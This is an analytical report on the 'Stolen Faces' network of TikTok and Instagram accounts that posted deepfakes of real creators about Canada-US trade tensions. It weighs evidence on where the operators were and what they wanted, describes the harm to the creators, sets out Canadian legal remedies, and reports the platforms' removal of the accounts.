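In July 2026, before the network's first known video appeared, TikTok announced a plan that might have suited this problem better. It said it would test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). *TikTok rolls out bold AI transparency drive in Africa* (Patel, 2026) reported that the measures announced that month included new systems to identify and limit such spam.

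TikTok's test of its upgraded system seems to have started late for this network, and may not have started in time at all. On 1 October, when the accounts had been posting for almost eight weeks, 黃 reported that TikTok would begin the test in the coming weeks.

Concentrating on political accounts could reduce the share of false labels. Suppose TikTok used the last detector in the table on 10,000 videos from suspicious political accounts, and 500 of the videos were deepfakes. It would label about 390 deepfakes and 76 genuine videos, so only about 16% of the labels would be wrong. The share would be lower because deepfakes were more common among these videos, even though the detector was no more accurate.

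Looking at whole accounts also gives TikTok more evidence. If each video had an independent 4% chance of being labelled, an account with 11 videos, the average, would have about a 36% chance of receiving at least one label (1 − 0.96¹¹). That label could prompt TikTok to check the account's other videos. The labels may have clustered on a few accounts, in which case fewer accounts would have come to TikTok's attention.

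TikTok could also search for shared captions and typing errors like those that led the McGill researchers to the network, without having to decide whether the mouth in each video was real. It already removes fake accounts in large numbers, with more than 86 million taken down in the first three months of 2026, according to 黃.

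## Where the network was run from and what it may be for

Steel and colleagues concluded that the network is "almost certainly" run from outside North America. They based this on the hours when the accounts posted, the times when they were registered, Chinese-language settings on some accounts and a Chinese registration on others. They call the Chinese settings and registrations "the only lead we have on a country" and don't name a government.

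### Posting hours

Software can upload videos at any hour, but people usually prepare the files, start the software and deal with its errors while they are awake. If a network goes quiet at the same time every day, those hours roughly indicate when its operators are asleep.

Suppose, for example, that the accounts were silent every day from 17:00 to 23:00 UTC, the standard time from which countries calculate their own. The table shows those invented hours in local time for early October.

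| Place | Offset from UTC | Local time of the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | −7 hours | 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. |
| Toronto | −4 hours | 1 p.m. to 7 p.m. |
| Amsterdam | +2 hours | 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. |
| Delhi | +5½ hours | 10:30 p.m. to 4:30 a.m. |
| Hanoi | +7 hours | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Beijing | +8 hours | 1 a.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Tokyo | +9 hours | 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. |

If the operators stopped posting for the night between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. local time, they would be in a time zone between UTC+6 and UTC+9. That range runs from Bangladesh to Japan and includes Perth, Australia. Vietnam and China are only one hour apart, and bedtimes vary by more than that, so posting times can't be used to distinguish between the two countries.

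Steel and colleagues found that the network's activity drops during the night in East and Southeast Asia. This lull suggests that most of the operators keep similar hours. If half of them had been in Canada, their afternoon posts would have filled much of the gap.

Scheduled posting could hide where the operators were, because someone in Toronto could prepare videos in the afternoon and have software release them at 3 a.m. But a person scheduling videos for Canadians would probably avoid the hours when Canadians are asleep, leaving a lull from midnight to 6 a.m. in Toronto, which is noon to 6 p.m. in Beijing. The operators could also have imitated Asian hours to mislead investigators, which would have taken little effort. But they were careless elsewhere, repeating typing errors across accounts and giving Andrei Jikh six contradictory scripts in eight days.

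The autumn clock changes could also help show where the operators were. Amsterdam's clocks went back on 25 October and Toronto's on 1 November, while China and Vietnam don't change theirs. If the operators were in Europe and kept to their usual routine, their quiet period would have shifted an hour later in UTC from 25 October. The network posted roughly 1,000 videos between then and 4 November, which should be enough to show whether the quiet period shifted.

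### Registration times, languages and country labels

Tools for scheduling posts don't usually open new accounts, so scheduling can't easily explain why the registration times also don't fit North America. Buying accounts could explain it, because a bought account keeps the date and time at which the seller created it, and perhaps the seller's language and country. Ross and colleagues explain that platforms often judge an account's trustworthiness by its age, so an operator may do better to buy and rebrand an old account than to start a new one. A few of the 20 Alberta channels they studied had carried very different videos, some of them 18 years old.

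Scheduling posts would distort the posting hours, and buying accounts would distort the registration times. An operator in North America would have had to do both, and the two misleading patterns would have had to match by chance. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a much stronger case for a location outside North America than either could alone.

Hired workers are harder to rule out. A North American who paid people in Asia to open the accounts and post the videos would have produced the same data. The accounts would still be operated from Asia, but the person in charge would be elsewhere.

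A Chinese-language setting is weaker evidence of location. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Canada all have many Chinese speakers, and a second-hand phone or bought account may keep its previous owner's language.

Instagram lists the Raven account as based in China. But neither Instagram nor TikTok normally works in mainland China, where TikTok's parent company offers a separate app, Douyin. An operator there would usually connect through a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Some accounts run from China could therefore have other countries' labels, and people elsewhere could get a Chinese label by buying an account.

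An account's location label on X can be right even when it looks suspicious. X listed accounts connected with two of the Alberta channels as Dutch, which the technology blog Pixel Envy attributed to a VPN in *The Online Spam Campaign to Support Alberta Separatism*. CBC News then traced some of the channels to the Netherlands, and Pixel Envy conceded in *Dutch YouTubers Behind Alberta Separatist Videos, Finds CBC News* that "it was not a VPN connection after all".

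In Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026), the CBC reporter Eric Szeto says the label was a first clue but "not enough for us". His team found a voice actor in Calgary who had recorded a script about Alberta separatism as an audition, and the recording had ended up on YouTube. The actor said that people in the Netherlands had hired him, and he gave the reporters contacts and scripts. Investigators of the Stolen Faces network have no such witness, because the operators took their footage from existing videos and didn't need to contact the people in it.

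Other operations have left signs pointing to several countries. TIME's *Meta Takes Down 'Largest Ever' Chinese Influence Operation* describes one that originated in China but relied on fake followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, so the followers' locations would have been misleading evidence of where it was run from. The operation also took over unrelated Facebook pages, including one that had advertised lingerie.

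### From a location to a government

Even proof that the operators were in China wouldn't show that the Chinese government employed them. Investigators also need evidence that ties the accounts to an institution or its interests.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), an American think tank, found evidence of both where a network on X was run from and whose narratives it pushed. Several accounts were in Hong Kong or connected through a Chinese version of the app, and the accounts were most active during Chinese business hours. They also defended Beijing's repression of the Uyghurs and echoed Chinese state media. There is similar evidence of where the Stolen Faces network was run from, but its accounts don't push any foreign government's narratives, according to CityNews.

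Timing can sometimes identify an institution as well as a region. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* describes 11 websites that posted on the same schedule as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, to the minute. The security firm Graphika found those sites in August 2025, and a French government agency has since identified 13 that CGTN managed. The Stolen Faces posting hours narrow the list of suspects far less, because they only match daytime in East Asia, where more than a billion people live.

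The claims about the network's origin therefore deserve different levels of confidence:

| Claim | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operators are outside North America | Almost certain | Posting and registration times |
| They are in East or Southeast Asia | Probable | The drop in activity during the night there |
| They are in China | Only a lead | Language settings and registrations on some accounts |
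| They work for a government | No government identified | No known institutional link or government narrative |

U.S. intelligence agencies use "almost certainly" for probabilities of 95% to 99% and "probably" for 55% to 80%. Steel and colleagues may not have had those ranges in mind, but the two terms can express very different levels of confidence. Press reports have blurred some of the distinctions. CityNews calls the network "likely based outside of Canada", which is vaguer and less confident than the researchers' conclusion. Serapio places it "possibly in east or south Asia", although the researchers wrote about Southeast Asia.

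### The Alberta YouTube channels

The centre's two earlier cases show that it can be hard to infer a network's purpose from its political content. The 20 YouTube channels that Ross and colleagues investigated in April 2026 had posted 4,474 videos about Alberta and other subjects since May 2025. The researchers split the videos into one-minute segments and used a language model to classify the statements about the province in each one. They did the same for six channels run by real Albertan secessionists.

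In videos that mentioned Alberta, 65% of the inauthentic channels' segments portrayed the province as a victim of unfair treatment, compared with 40% of the real secessionists' segments. About 7% of the inauthentic channels' segments favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6% of the secessionists'. Ross and colleagues found the evidence on origin and intent inconclusive, and they couldn't determine which countries the videos came from, according to The Tyee's *Dishonest Online Campaign Support Alberta Separatism* (2026). But they thought the exaggerated grievances and support for annexation made political influence "a plausible objective".

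A few weeks later, CBC linked three Dutch nationals to the videos. One admitted his involvement to the Dutch broadcaster BNR, and the other two denied theirs, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026). The three had links to an online course on making money from anonymous YouTube channels. Szeto's team concluded that the motive was money, not government propaganda. Buffalo Toronto Public Media put the potential income at thousands of dollars a month. The company behind the course denied intending to influence politics. YouTube closed 30 channels after reviewing the findings.

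CBC found Dutch connections for at least three of the 20 channels, so its findings may not apply to all of them. Still, the channels' videos had a much more consistent political message than the Stolen Faces videos, and people who wanted an income apparently made at least some of them.

A business may favour one side because that side attracts more attention. Yotam Ophir, who studies misinformation at the University at Buffalo, gave the example of Macedonian teenagers who set up hundreds of pro-Trump accounts in 2016. They had learned that pro-Clinton accounts attracted less engagement.

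### The Facebook pages

Lavigne and colleagues found that most of the people running the 340 Facebook pages were in Vietnam, and that the pages had published 355,296 posts since 2025, including 3,919 on the busiest day, 4 May 2026. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares.

The operators used AI to write false stories about politicians, celebrities and sports. A Facebook post sent readers to a website that looked like a news outlet, and automated advertising systems, including Google's, paid the website's owner to show ads to those readers. The money came from public bodies and private companies that knew nothing about it, according to Le Journal de Joliette (2026).

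CBC and Radio-Canada described the same method in a September investigation of a Vietnamese firm. *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit* (Downes, 2026) quotes their list of the advertisements on the firm's sites, including ones for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and Nova Scotia tourism.

The Facebook operators also reused one story template for politicians from opposing parties. They did not need a consistent political position, because angry readers from either side could see the same advertisement.

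Several similar businesses have been found in Southeast Asia. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes more than 750 Facebook pages, linked to Vietnam, that posted AI-generated stories aimed at Belgians. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a network linked to Cambodia that made money from anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim content. It had more than 500 Facebook pages, with 2.8 million followers, and 39 websites posing as American news outlets. A Southeast Asian base would therefore fit a commercial operation at least as well as a political one.

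| | Alberta channels | Facebook pages | Stolen Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20 on YouTube | 340 on Facebook | 293 on TikTok and Instagram |
| Output | 4,474 videos in about 11 months | 355,296 posts since 2025 | 3,201 videos in 89 days |
| Response | Nearly 40 million views | More than 95 million reactions, comments and shares | 22.1 million plays |
| Political position | For secession, sometimes for joining the United States | Varied between parties | Both sides of the trade war |
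| Source of income | YouTube revenue | Advertisements on linked websites | None visible |
| Location | The Netherlands, for at least three channels | Mostly Vietnam | Probably East or Southeast Asia |

The Alberta videos averaged about 8,900 views each, and the newer Stolen Faces network's videos averaged about 6,900 plays. The Stolen Faces videos were therefore not much less popular, although YouTube may count views differently from the way TikTok and Instagram count plays. But the network lacked a way to make money from that popularity.

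### A campaign linked to the Chinese state

Canada has also been the target of deepfakes that its government attributes to China. RRM Canada, a unit of the foreign ministry (Global Affairs Canada), monitors foreign disinformation. Its report *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to 'Spamouflage'* describes a campaign that began on 31 August 2024 and targeted ten Mandarin-speaking people in Canada. Transnational repression means a government's attempts to silence or punish people living abroad.

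The campaign produced 100 to 200 new posts a day on X, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its operators put deepfakes in the comments under posts by Canadian government bodies and news outlets, sometimes hundreds of links under one post. RRM Canada called the campaign nearly identical to one it had reported in autumn 2023, but much larger.

The 2023 campaign also used a real creator's likeness. ASPI's *CCP using information operations to harass Canadian politicians* (2023) describes deepfakes of Liu Xin, a political video blogger of Chinese heritage living in Canada. They made him appear to accuse Canadian politicians, mostly Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, of being corrupt, unfaithful or dishonest.

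The Stolen Faces network posted 108 videos a day at its peak, close to the output of the 2024 Spamouflage campaign. However, the Spamouflage operators attacked particular people and put the deepfakes where Canadian officials and journalists would see them, while the Stolen Faces operators used creators' faces for general political commentary and apparently relied on recommendations to find an audience. The 2024 campaign's likely beneficiary is clear from its targets, but nobody has identified a government or company that would benefit from the Stolen Faces videos.

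However, careless work doesn't rule out state involvement. In the Chinese operation that TIME describes, some supposedly personal posts seemed to have come from the same numbered list.

### What each purpose would predict

Steel and colleagues write that they don't know what the network is for. According to CityNews, they suggest that the operators could be building audiences to use later, testing a tool or service, or working for someone who wants to influence Canadians. Immediate profit is another possibility, since money explained both of the centre's earlier cases. Each purpose would lead investigators to expect different evidence:

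| Purpose | What it would predict | Evidence that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate profit | Links, advertisements, products or platform payments | Payment records from TikTok or Instagram |
| Building audiences | Followers, stable identities and a later change of subject | Accounts for sale, or with new names and content |
| Testing a tool or service | Many variations on the same material | Sales material that shows the same technique |
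| Paid influence | Content that serves a client's interests | A contract, invoice or set of instructions |

**Immediate profit** is the explanation with the weakest support. The researchers found no visible way for the accounts to make money. They could have missed direct payments from the platforms, because outsiders can't see these, but few accounts are likely to have qualified. TikTok's creator payment programme has required at least 10,000 followers. The network's TikTok accounts had fewer than 61,000 followers between them, so at most six could have met that requirement. The lack of apparent earnings also makes the network a poor match for the 101 fake news accounts that Indicator found on TikTok, which tried to hold viewers for the three seconds needed for "a potentially monetizable view".

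**Building audiences** would explain why the accounts weren't selling anything yet. The operators could later add links, switch to advertising or sell the accounts. The operators of some Alberta channels did something similar when they deleted their old videos and switched to subjects such as true crime. Many of the Stolen Faces accounts were only a few weeks old, so their operators may not have reached that stage.

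But the operators weren't very good at attracting followers. The TikTok accounts averaged fewer than 240 followers each, while the Facebook pages had a median of 11,000. A creator who contradicts himself every day or two gives people little reason to follow him. The accounts may still have had some value, because a buyer who wants to avoid suspicion might pay for an older account with a record of popular videos, even if it has few followers.

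**Testing a tool or service** would explain the repetition better. The operators reused clips and stories many times while varying the scripts, the faces and the narrators' nationality. Someone building a program to make and distribute such videos would want to know which combinations attracted viewers and which ones TikTok labelled. In that case, the operators would have used both sides of the trade war only as convenient material.

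A test would be hard to distinguish from ordinary spam. A careful test would change one thing at a time, for example by giving several faces the same script and posting the videos at the same hour. Researchers could look for that pattern in the 161 ultimatum videos. A test wouldn't necessarily need 293 accounts, although a company might want that many to show customers what its service could do.

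**Paid influence** would normally promote a message that suits the client, but the network's videos took both sides. This makes it unlikely that someone hired the operators to win support for the tariffs, Carney or any other cause. A client might still want to make Canadians angry with each other, regardless of who won the argument. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used two fake Facebook pages to call opposing groups to the same protest in Houston.

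A client may also get poor value from a contractor. *Baybridge* (Charon, 2025) describes Chinese marketing firms that had connections to the state's propaganda apparatus and ran hundreds of inauthentic news websites for foreign audiences. It finds that the firms were technically sophisticated but their operations were dysfunctional. If a client paid the Stolen Faces operators by the video or the play, they would have had a reason to post whatever was popular and ignore the contradictions. The client's message might then be hard to find, but some trace of it should still appear in the scripts.

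The absence of any government's narratives makes a state client less likely but does not rule one out. In an invented example, nine in ten state campaigns include their government's narratives, and one in 20 commercial networks includes a government's narratives by chance. Finding none would then reduce the odds of a state campaign, relative to a commercial network, to about a tenth of their earlier value (0.10 ÷ 0.95). An investigator who first thought the two equally likely would still give the state campaign a chance of nearly 10%.

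The operators may not have had a serious purpose. Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology expert whom Serapio interviewed, said people can make such videos "out of pure boredom". Boredom could easily explain a few accounts, but it's a less convincing explanation for a network this large.

Testing and audience-building fit the evidence best, and both would probably be commercial. The operators could also have had more than one purpose. A company could test its software, keep the successful accounts and later offer the service to political clients. The roughly 510 videos (16%) that weren't about Canada might help show which explanation is right. A client trying to influence Canadians would have little use for videos about unrelated subjects or other countries' politics, but a spammer or software developer would have good reason to try them.

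## What happened to the creators whose faces were used

The operators used deepfakes of real people to voice invented opinions. The McGill researchers identified 226 of these people, and Steel and colleagues say that some are Canadian.

### Cole Bennett

Cole Bennett, 29, is a political commentator who covers Alberta, Canada and the United States. Serapio reports that he attracted hundreds of thousands of followers in two years. In October 2026, while Bennett was posting about Alberta's referendum, some followers sent him videos that combined his face with an AI voice. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words," he said.

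Serapio calls these the latest incidents, so people had apparently faked Bennett before. Nobody has publicly linked the videos to the Stolen Faces accounts.

A fake of Bennett is harder to spot by its topic than the fake of Ashley Hetherington. Someone who follows Hetherington for her thoughts on dating has reason to be surprised by a video of her discussing Alberta's referendum. Bennett talks about Alberta regularly, so a fabricated opinion could pass for one of his ordinary posts. If the fake took a position he opposes, viewers who believed it might accuse him of changing sides when they saw his real videos.

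Bennett's followers warned him, but a less popular creator might never hear about a fake. Suppose TikTok shows a fake to Canadians at random, and each of the 6,900 plays of an average video comes from a different person. If a creator has 300,000 followers among Canada's 41 million people, about 50 followers would see it. If she has 3,000, there is a 60% chance that none would. TikTok doesn't choose viewers at random, and people who like a creator probably see more videos that resemble hers, so her followers may be more likely to see the fake than this estimate suggests, but creators with small followings are still the least likely to get a warning.

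### What the fakes cost

The best-documented harm is false attribution. Raven's reel shows Hetherington saying things she never said, and the contradictory scripts do the same to Andrei Jikh. The videos evidently fooled some viewers, but many of them probably didn't know whose face they were seeing. Creators could be harmed later if a relative, employer or sponsor recognized the face and took the opinions for the creator's own.

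The creators may have lost some of their followers' trust, but so far this is only a fear. Bennett's case offers some reassurance because the followers who contacted him had realized the videos were fake. But followers who believed a fake would have been less likely to write and might have left. Comparing the change in the creators' follower counts after the fakes appeared with the change for similar creators could show whether followers left.

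The other creators may have been harmed even if they haven't spoken publicly. Weeks writes in *The digital safety skill I hope you'll never use* that first-person accounts from deepfake victims are scarce in Canada because most targets choose to stay anonymous. She quotes a Toronto law student whose likeness was used in sexually explicit AI videos on TikTok. The student skipped classes and feared that "no one was going to believe that it wasn't me". Sexual deepfakes are a far more intimate violation than a false opinion on tariffs, but a creator may also worry about having to prove that a convincing video is fake.

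Fakes can also harm a person's business, as some American lawyers have found. *TikTok Lawyers Face Their AI Clones* (Rabiyah, 2026) describes how a TikTok account impersonating the practice of Mohammad Saleem, an immigration attorney, tricked immigrants into paying thousands of dollars in fake legal fees. At its peak in May 2025, the account had more than 90,000 followers, compared with 160,000 for his real one. Another account posted an AI-generated video in which Saleem appeared to ask potential clients to contact him on WhatsApp, at a number unconnected to him.

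*Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reports similar worries among Canadian physicians, who warn that advertisements with the faces of prominent doctors are taking patients' money, endangering their health and eroding public trust. The Stolen Faces videos had no visible products or payment links, so viewers had no obvious way to lose money and blame the creator. A sponsor might still drop a creator who seems to have taken up divisive politics, but there is no public evidence that any sponsor did.

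In August 2024, Saleem began reporting the account that imitated his practice. It was still active in April 2026, and getting it shut down took him more than two years.

No comparable record exists of how long Stolen Faces creators spent reporting videos, but the video counts allow a rough estimate of the work involved. The network posted at most about 14 videos per identified person. At an assumed 15 minutes each, saving and reporting 14 videos would take three and a half hours. Finding them could take much longer because the operators posted under unrelated names. Hetherington, for example, would have been unlikely to find Raven's reel by searching for her own name.

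### Reporting a fake to the platform

Weeks advises people to start by reporting a deepfake on the platform where they found it. Before reporting it, a creator should save the video, its address and the account name, because a successful report may remove evidence she would need later. Her report should also link to her original footage, so that a moderator can compare it with Raven's reel instead of having to judge from the reel alone whether it looks fake.

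The type of complaint also matters. An impersonation report makes sense for an account that used Saleem's name and offered his services. It fits the Raven account less well, because that account used Hetherington's face without claiming to be her. The missing AI label or the copied footage would be a clearer ground for complaint there.

This is the cheapest remedy, and it doesn't require anyone to find the operator. But the platform decides whether to remove the video, and removal doesn't stop the operator from posting the same clip on another account. Pelley reports that there is still no clear way to get deepfake videos taken down.

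Researchers seem to have had more success in getting TikTok to act than individuals usually do. One day after the McGill report appeared, TikTok announced that it had removed accounts in the network, according to CTV News. A creator who reports a single video gives TikTok much less evidence than researchers who have linked 257 accounts, and she attracts less press attention.

TikTok's new likeness alerts may spare some public figures from having to search for deepfakes of themselves. CTV News' *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) covers the worldwide launch, but NetNewsLedger's *TikTok rolls out likeness alerts and an AI-content checker* (2026) cautions that the alerts have important limits.

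### Misappropriation of personality and the privacy statutes

If the platform doesn't help, a creator can consider going to court. Only some of the main Canadian remedies cover a video that isn't selling anything, and some require the operator's name.

| Remedy | Covers a political video that sells nothing? | Works without identifying the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Misappropriation of personality | Doubtful | Not usually |
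| Provincial privacy statutes | Depends on the province | Not usually |
| Quebec's Civil Code | Yes | Not usually |
| Defamation | Yes, if the words damage the creator's reputation | Not usually |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes, through takedown notices |

Misappropriation of personality is a tort, a wrong for which one person can sue another. Ontario's Court of Appeal recognized it in 1973, in a case about a car company's use of a photograph of the football player Bobby Krouse. Krouse lost because the company hadn't suggested that he endorsed its cars. In 1977 the water-skier George Athans won a similar case against a summer camp that had based a drawing in its advertising on his best-known photograph. The judge awarded him $500, roughly what he could have charged for permission.

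These cases protect a person's ability to sell the use of her image. Hetherington would have had a strong claim if Raven had made her recommend a brand of vitamins, but Raven's reel promoted no product. She could argue that the operators used her face to build accounts they might later sell, but she would need evidence of that plan. Canadian courts also distinguish between using someone to sell a product and making her the subject of a work. In 1996 an Ontario judge relied on that distinction to reject a claim by the pianist Glenn Gould's estate over a book of photographs of him and interviews with him. The distinction wouldn't help the operators much, because Hetherington wasn't the subject of Raven's reel.

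A creator's protection depends partly on where she lives. British Columbia, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, and Newfoundland and Labrador have privacy statutes that let people sue without proving financial loss. British Columbia's likeness provision covers advertising and other trade in goods or services, which creates the same difficulty. The other three provinces' provisions extend to other kinds of gain or advantage, which could include testing a commercial tool or building an audience, two of the most plausible explanations for the network. Alberta and Ontario rely mainly on torts that judges have developed.

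One of those torts fits the videos better. In 2019 an Ontario judge allowed a claim for publicity that places someone in a "false light". The plaintiff must show that a reasonable person would find the false impression highly offensive, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The operators certainly knew that Hetherington hadn't spoken Raven's words, but a judge might not consider a mild opinion about job losses highly offensive. A creator outside Ontario also couldn't count on her province's courts to accept the tort.

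*We are not ready for deepfakes*, an essay on the Canadian Bar Association's website, argues that Canada's privacy torts don't adequately address the particular harm deepfakes cause. It also notes that people who post their faces on TikTok and Instagram are easier to deepfake. Creators can hardly avoid that risk, because showing their faces is part of the job.

### Quebec's Civil Code

Quebec offers the clearest protection. Under Article 36 of its Civil Code, it is an invasion of privacy to use a person's name, image, likeness or voice for anything other than legitimately informing the public. A creator doesn't have to show that anyone used her face to sell something, and a fabricated statement about tariffs doesn't legitimately inform the public.

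In *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a $2,000 award to a woman who had been photographed at 17 while sitting on a step in Montreal. An arts magazine had published the picture without her consent. Quebec's protection applied even though the picture was genuine and didn't insult her. A creator whose face was altered to make them appear to say false things would have a stronger complaint.

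Aubry knew whom to sue, though, and could collect the money from a magazine and a photographer, both in Quebec. A Quebec creator in the Stolen Faces videos might have little trouble showing that someone had violated her rights but still have nobody to collect from.

### Defamation

In most of Canada, someone suing for defamation must show that the words referred to her, that at least one other person received them and that they would lower her reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. The court then presumes the words are false, and the defendant has to prove a defence, such as truth or fair comment.

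The first two requirements are easy to meet if viewers recognize the creator. The third depends on the script. A fake in which Jikh predicts a "real estate correction" wouldn't disgrace him. One in which a creator praised violence or insulted her followers would be much more damaging. A commentator such as Bennett might argue that a fabricated reversal of his views makes him look dishonest, because his audience expects him to mean what he says.

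The contradictions between videos could help a creator's defamation claim. Perhaps no single Jikh reel is defamatory, but someone who saw several might conclude that Jikh would say anything for attention. His lawyer would have to persuade a court to consider the reels together and show that at least some viewers had seen more than one.

### Copyright in the original video

Copyright is probably a creator's most practical legal tool. A person who films herself usually owns the copyright in the video, and anyone who copies a substantial part of it needs permission or a legal exception. Raven took 21 seconds of Hetherington's four minutes, or about 9%, but courts consider how important the copied part is as well as how long it is. Those 21 seconds also supplied nearly all of the reel's visuals.

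Canadian law gives authors a separate right to object when someone alters their work in a way that harms their honour or reputation. The artist Michael Snow used it in 1982, after a Toronto shopping centre tied Christmas ribbons around the necks of his sculpted geese. A judge ordered the centre to remove the ribbons. Redrawing a creator's mouth to change everything she appears to say is a more serious alteration than adding ribbons.

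A Canadian court can award a creator $500 to $20,000 for each work copied for commercial purposes, or $100 to $5,000 in total for non-commercial copying, even if she doesn't prove her losses. A lack of visible income could therefore reduce an award as well as weaken a claim for misappropriation.

For a creator whose deepfake is still getting views, removal matters more than damages. Canada's copyright system requires a hosting service to pass a complaint on to the user but not to take the video down. American law gives companies a stronger incentive to remove material, because they keep their protection from copyright liability if they promptly remove it after a valid notice. Creators outside the United States can also send these notices. The operator can dispute a notice, but he must give his name and address and accept the authority of a court, so he has good reason to abandon the video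 if he wants to stay anonymous.

Each copyright notice covers particular copies, so a creator must find every new one. She can't use copyright if an employer or photographer owns the footage, and she can't easily use it against an AI-generated figure that resembles her but copies none of her videos. Operators could switch to such figures if notices became a serious nuisance, although TikTok labelled the network's AI avatars far more often than its altered footage.

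### Suing someone nobody can identify

Apart from copyright notices, most of these remedies require a defendant. Canadian courts allow claims against unknown people, and a judge can order a company to disclose what it knows about an account's owner. Lawyers call this a Norwich order, after an English case from 1973. A platform might then hand over an email address, a phone number and the IP addresses used to log in.

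In an ordinary dispute, the order may be enough to find a former employee or a hostile neighbour. The Stolen Faces operators could have used throwaway email addresses, a VPN and accounts bought from a stranger, in which case the order might lead only to the seller. A second order against a foreign phone company would usually require help from a foreign court.

Even if a creator found the operator in East or Southeast Asia, she would have to persuade a Canadian court that it could hear the case, which is possible if the harm occurred in her province. She would then have to serve the operator abroad and, if she won, ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. He could close his accounts at any point. An award like those to Athans ($500) and Aubry ($2,000) would cover only a small fraction of her legal costs.

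When a defendant can't be found, a court can sometimes order a company that distributes his material to stop. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a distributor had left British Columbia and kept selling disputed products online from an unknown location. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove the distributor's websites from search results worldwide. An American court later blocked enforcement of that order in the United States. A creator might get a similar order against TikTok or Instagram, but she would need money and time, and the operator could repost the clip within minutes.

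### Reform proposals and the problem of satire

Recent Canadian reforms mostly protect people in situations unlike the creators'. Parliament passed the Strong and Free Elections Act in June 2026. According to Nichols's *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* (2026), the law closes some loopholes and exempts parody and satire. Its ban might cover a fake of Mark Carney announcing cancelled defence contracts. If the fake instead showed an ordinary creator describing the same invented cancellation, it would not be a deepfake of a political figure, though it could also mislead voters about Carney.

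Canada was also moving to criminalize non-consensual sexual deepfakes in May 2026, after court rulings exposed gaps that had let perpetrators avoid conviction. The new offence wouldn't help creators whose faces were used in videos about tariffs, because those videos aren't sexual. In McGill University's *Rise of AI deepfakes fuels urgent call for stronger protections* (2026), the management professor Emmanuelle Vaast calls the proposal a step in the right direction but says platforms must also limit the spread of harmful content.

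A general right over one's likeness would cover more of the Stolen Faces videos. In 2025 the Danish government proposed giving people copyright-style control over realistic digital imitations of their bodies, faces and voices. That April, members of the U.S. Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a right over digital replicas and let people demand that replicas be removed. Both proposals included exceptions for satire and parody.

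Critics doubt that such exceptions would be enough. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the NO FAKES Act would encourage companies to remove lawful speech. A moderator may have a minute to decide whether a video is satire, when a court could need days. Operators could also write "parody" on every profile and claim an exemption for videos that contain no joke.

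Canadian lawmakers also face constitutional limits. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down the crime of spreading false news, because the Charter of Rights protects even deliberate falsehoods from overly broad restrictions. In 2021 an Ontario judge struck down a ban on certain false statements about election candidates, partly because it could punish people who believed what they were saying.

A narrow likeness law would be easier to defend than a general ban on falsehood. It could apply only when a reasonable viewer would believe the person said the words and the poster knew the person hadn't. A court would have to decide whether Jikh had said that Canada's economy was collapsing, not whether it was. An obvious comic imitation of Trump would remain legal. Realistic satire would still be a problem, because some of it works by briefly fooling people before the joke becomes clear.

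Even with a well-written law, Bennett and Hetherington couldn't name the operator, so the law's practical value would depend on whether they could enforce it against a platform. Enforcement against platforms also poses the greatest risk to satire, because a company that faces a penalty for leaving up a fake, but none for removing a joke, has good reason to remove both.

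## The removal of the accounts and what Canada requires of platforms

TikTok removed accounts in the Stolen Faces network within two days of the researchers' last check. Steel and colleagues found all 293 accounts active on 11 November 2026 and published their report the next day. The Canadian Press story about the report appeared on CityNews at 2:11 p.m. and still included no response from either company when it was updated at 4:29. CTV News reported at 11:33 the next morning that TikTok had removed accounts associated with the network.

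The accounts had been posting for 14 weeks by then, so the report, or a journalist's questions about it, very likely prompted the removal. TikTok may also have been investigating already. Researchers sometimes send a platform their findings before they publish.

### What the companies didn't disclose

The coverage includes no statement from Meta about the network's 36 Instagram accounts, which drew 18% of the plays, and it isn't clear whether Meta removed any of them. Neither company appears to have said publicly how many accounts it removed, which rule the accounts broke or whether copies have reappeared.

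"Accounts associated with a network" could mean all 257 TikTok accounts or a few dozen, and platforms do sometimes remove only part of a network. On 24 April 2025, during the federal election campaign, Lavigne and colleagues checked the fraudulent Facebook pages they had identified and found that Meta had removed 41% by the morning and 55% by the end of the day.

The rule that TikTok applied would affect how much the public learns. TikTok's regular reports on what it calls covert influence operations list each network's size, audience and where TikTok thinks it was run from, but they don't include ordinary spam. In April 2026 TikTok reviewed 304 accounts that used AI avatars to support Trump, a network about as large as Stolen Faces. It found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that spammers were seeking engagement, according to The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump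 avatars emerge on social media* (2026).

A similar finding here would support the commercial explanations for the network. If TikTok instead decided this was an influence operation, a later report could name a country as its source, which the McGill researchers couldn't do.

Meta discloses less about its enforcement than TikTok does. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* describes an experiment in which researchers bought fake engagement and watched how platforms responded. Only TikTok discussed the findings with them and published detailed enforcement data. Meta published removal figures for Facebook but no equivalent figures for Instagram.

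### What a takedown achieves

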